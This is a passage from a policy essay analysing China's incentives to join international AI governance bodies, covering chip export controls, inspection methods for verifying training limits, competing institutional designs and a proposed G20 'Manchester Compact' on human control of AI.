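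Computing power is China's main weakness, since the United States has about five times as much as China in the largest AI supercomputers. The latest American restrictions on advanced chips took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The shortage makes an offer of chips more valuable to China, but Beijing is less likely to believe the offer after each new restriction.

China has ways to press Washington in return. Its rare earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, although the United States keeps asking for more. America's partners are also not fully united. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that nine other participants in Pax Silica joined the United States in signing a new declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains. The coalition had about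 two dozen members in August.

Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese had learned not to keep their side of a bargain all at once: "They'll do it step by step." China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026, for example, but has bought only a fraction of the other promised farm goods. If Beijing treated an AI body the same way, it might open one data center in return for one delivery of chips and then wait. A treaty that required China to stop its largest training runs on the first day would not fit this approach.

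Beijing has some reason for caution. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, a US senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status, one of the main benefits China gained by joining the WTO. The bill may not pass, but it shows that Congress can try to take back a concession after 25 years.

### Who would inspect whom

Inspection would be one of the largest burdens of joining a strict AI body, though its size depends on the method. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that physical inspection could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. Chips that report their own location would reveal much less, but engineers would first have to protect them better against tampering.

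It is harder to check that a known data center is not training a large model. Inspectors could rerun samples of its declared work in another facility, but both governments would have to trust that facility with their secrets. A cruder method is to limit how much data can leave each group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users' questions but would be of little use in a bigger training run, and inspectors would not have to read any code. Scher and Thiergart think this method needs only minor changes to existing technology, whereas most of the others they review would take years to develop. A body founded in the next year or two would therefore depend mainly on on-site inspections.

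Many of the inspected sites would be American. Scher and Thiergart consider a future in which China mostly inspects the United States. If inspections were proportional to current computing power, inspectors would visit American sites five times as often as Chinese ones. China accepted intrusive inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention because the rules bound everyone, and with AI inspections it would also learn more than it revealed. The strongest resistance might come from American companies and the Pentagon.

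China might still have more to hide, because a count of its chips would show how many restricted ones had reached the country and how good its own replacements were. Washington could use this to tighten its export controls, so Beijing would want a guarantee that inspectors' findings would not reach the officials who license exports. Forethought's plan offers China neither that guarantee nor reciprocity. The American-led project would oversee China's largest training runs, while only the founders would host the project's own data centers.

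### Four designs

An offer to sell China a minority share could take two very different forms. Under Bostrom's scheme, foreigners would buy shares in an American company, and their governments would not have to limit anything at home. China could take the profits and keep its own program, as it did in Intelsat and Galileo. Washington could still stop the company from selling its products to China, so Beijing would probably see the shares as an investment, not a source of technology. Under Forethought's scheme, China would have to ask an American-led project for permission before any very large training run. This resembles the arms limits China has refused, and it would also have to pay up to $230 billion.

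Altman's standards forum would give countries access to American technology if they follow its rules, so it depends almost entirely on p. China would have to change its laboratories' practices first and then trust American officials to keep supplying it. As with missile exports, China might adopt only the standards it liked, and might do so even without a reward, because its own standards committee already lists many of the same dangers. The offer would be more credible if the sponsors delivered model weights for use inside China, because no one could later switch them off, but an American government worried about security would be very unlikely to agree.

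A technical association without votes would be much easier for China to join. One example is the network of AI safety institutes, with CnAISDA as a member or observer. China would not have to leave its organization in Shanghai or stop any training, so it would keep the full value of its alternatives, and O drops out of the condition. China then gains from joining whenever p × V is greater than C + S. If access to meetings and test methods were worth 10 (V), the burden of compliance were 2 (C) and the loss of status were 1 (S), China would gain even if it expected the others to keep their promises only a third of the time. The drawback for the sponsors is that an association requiring so little of China could not restrain it.

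Joint leadership, as Scher and colleagues propose, would spare China a lower status and make inspection reciprocal. The two governments have already set equal terms on a smaller matter, the September dialogue and incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are nearly identical apart from Trump's preferred name for AI. But China would give up far more under a ban on large training runs, because it would have to stop while the United States had better models and five times the computing power.

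A low cap on training would be less lopsided than a freeze on warheads. It would keep the American lead from growing, and monitors would lock up more American chips than Chinese ones. Beijing might therefore negotiate seriously, though Kastner and colleagues' theory predicts that it would ask for more than equality, perhaps chips or time to catch up. Beijing would also have to believe that the next American president would keep the agreement.

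### The Manchester Compact

A convenor other than the United States could reduce some of these drawbacks. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in December 2026 and hosts its summit in Manchester the following November (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026). On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact". It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

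The G20 would suit China because China is a full member, no member has a formal veto that others lack, and Taiwan does not belong. Nobody would have to create a junior rank. Xi has also repeatedly endorsed the compact's main principle. Judging by Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, Beijing would probably sign a general statement of this kind.

The independent checks would be harder. If each country's own institute did them, China could agree without giving up much, but if foreign experts had to examine Chinese models, Britain would meet the same resistance as the United States. Britain also cannot promise access to American chips or models, so p would still depend on Washington. Britain could at least bring other countries that worry about losing access into the talks, and they might ask for guarantees that would also help China.

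Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*), but Beijing has grounds to doubt this. In September he used his first UN speech to announce an AI defense partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). A separate UK-US technology deal, which *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes as partly revived, includes aligning the two countries' AI policies and developing standards together. China may also remember that Britain left it out of the practical session at Bletchley.

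Relations are good enough for talks. Xi and Burnham both promised to support multilateralism in their first call, in September, although Burnham also raised Hong Kong and human rights, according to ChinaTechNews' *Xi and Burnham* (2026). China's response depends largely on whom the compact is for. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, says Burnham hopes to unite rich countries behind common standards, on the model of Gordon Brown's work on financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. If rich countries wrote the standards before bringing them to the G20, China would again face rules that others had drafted. Trump, who rejects global AI rules, may refuse the compact before Xi has to decide.

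### Fear and a large American lead

All of this assumes that China can do fairly well outside a US-led body. That might stop being true if AI systems began to design their successors with little human help. In November, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models", and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It called the outcome highly uncertain. Burnham read the letter to a committee of MPs, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript.

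If the process did accelerate, the country with the most computing power would probably gain the most from it, and a lead of months could become permanent. If China stayed out of the body, it would face a far stronger United States and have no share in its technology. In the illustrative numbers, the value of staying out might fall from 30 to minus 20. China should then join if it saw more than a 10 percent chance of getting the promised access, so the doubt left by Galileo would not be enough to keep it out. European governments made a similar choice in 1964, when they accepted an American majority in Intelsat because they did not think they could build a rival system. Fear of losing control of AI could also lead Beijing to join, if it believed that only a single project, without competitors, could go slowly.

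If the United States were far enough ahead for China to need the promise, the promise would be less believable, because Washington would lose little by breaking it. Washington might not make an offer at all. Scher and Thiergart point out that if export controls and strong security preserved the lead, the United States could control frontier AI through its own laws, at least for a while, and international cooperation might be unnecessary. China's best chance of a good offer would come earlier, when the lead was large enough to worry Beijing but too small for Washington to feel safe.

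Fear of superintelligence also gives China a stronger reason to seek joint limits than to accept a junior seat. A Chinese leader who thought the technology might escape human control would gain little from owning 23 percent of the project that built it, unless China's membership made the project slower and more careful. That leader would want a say over when the project stops, but under Forethought's plan China would not control the switches.

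In the 1950s, when China was far behind the United States, Mao decided to build a nuclear bomb after repeated American nuclear threats. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Soviet engineers helped China for a time and because a bomb, unlike AI, does not help its owner build better ones. But the episode still shows that a large American lead can just as well drive Beijing to spend more on catching up.

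So far Beijing has not acted as if it expects to lose. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that worry about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, where the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. A government that feared falling behind for good would presumably buy every advanced chip it could get. China is allowed to buy H200s under license, but Bessent says it has ordered few.
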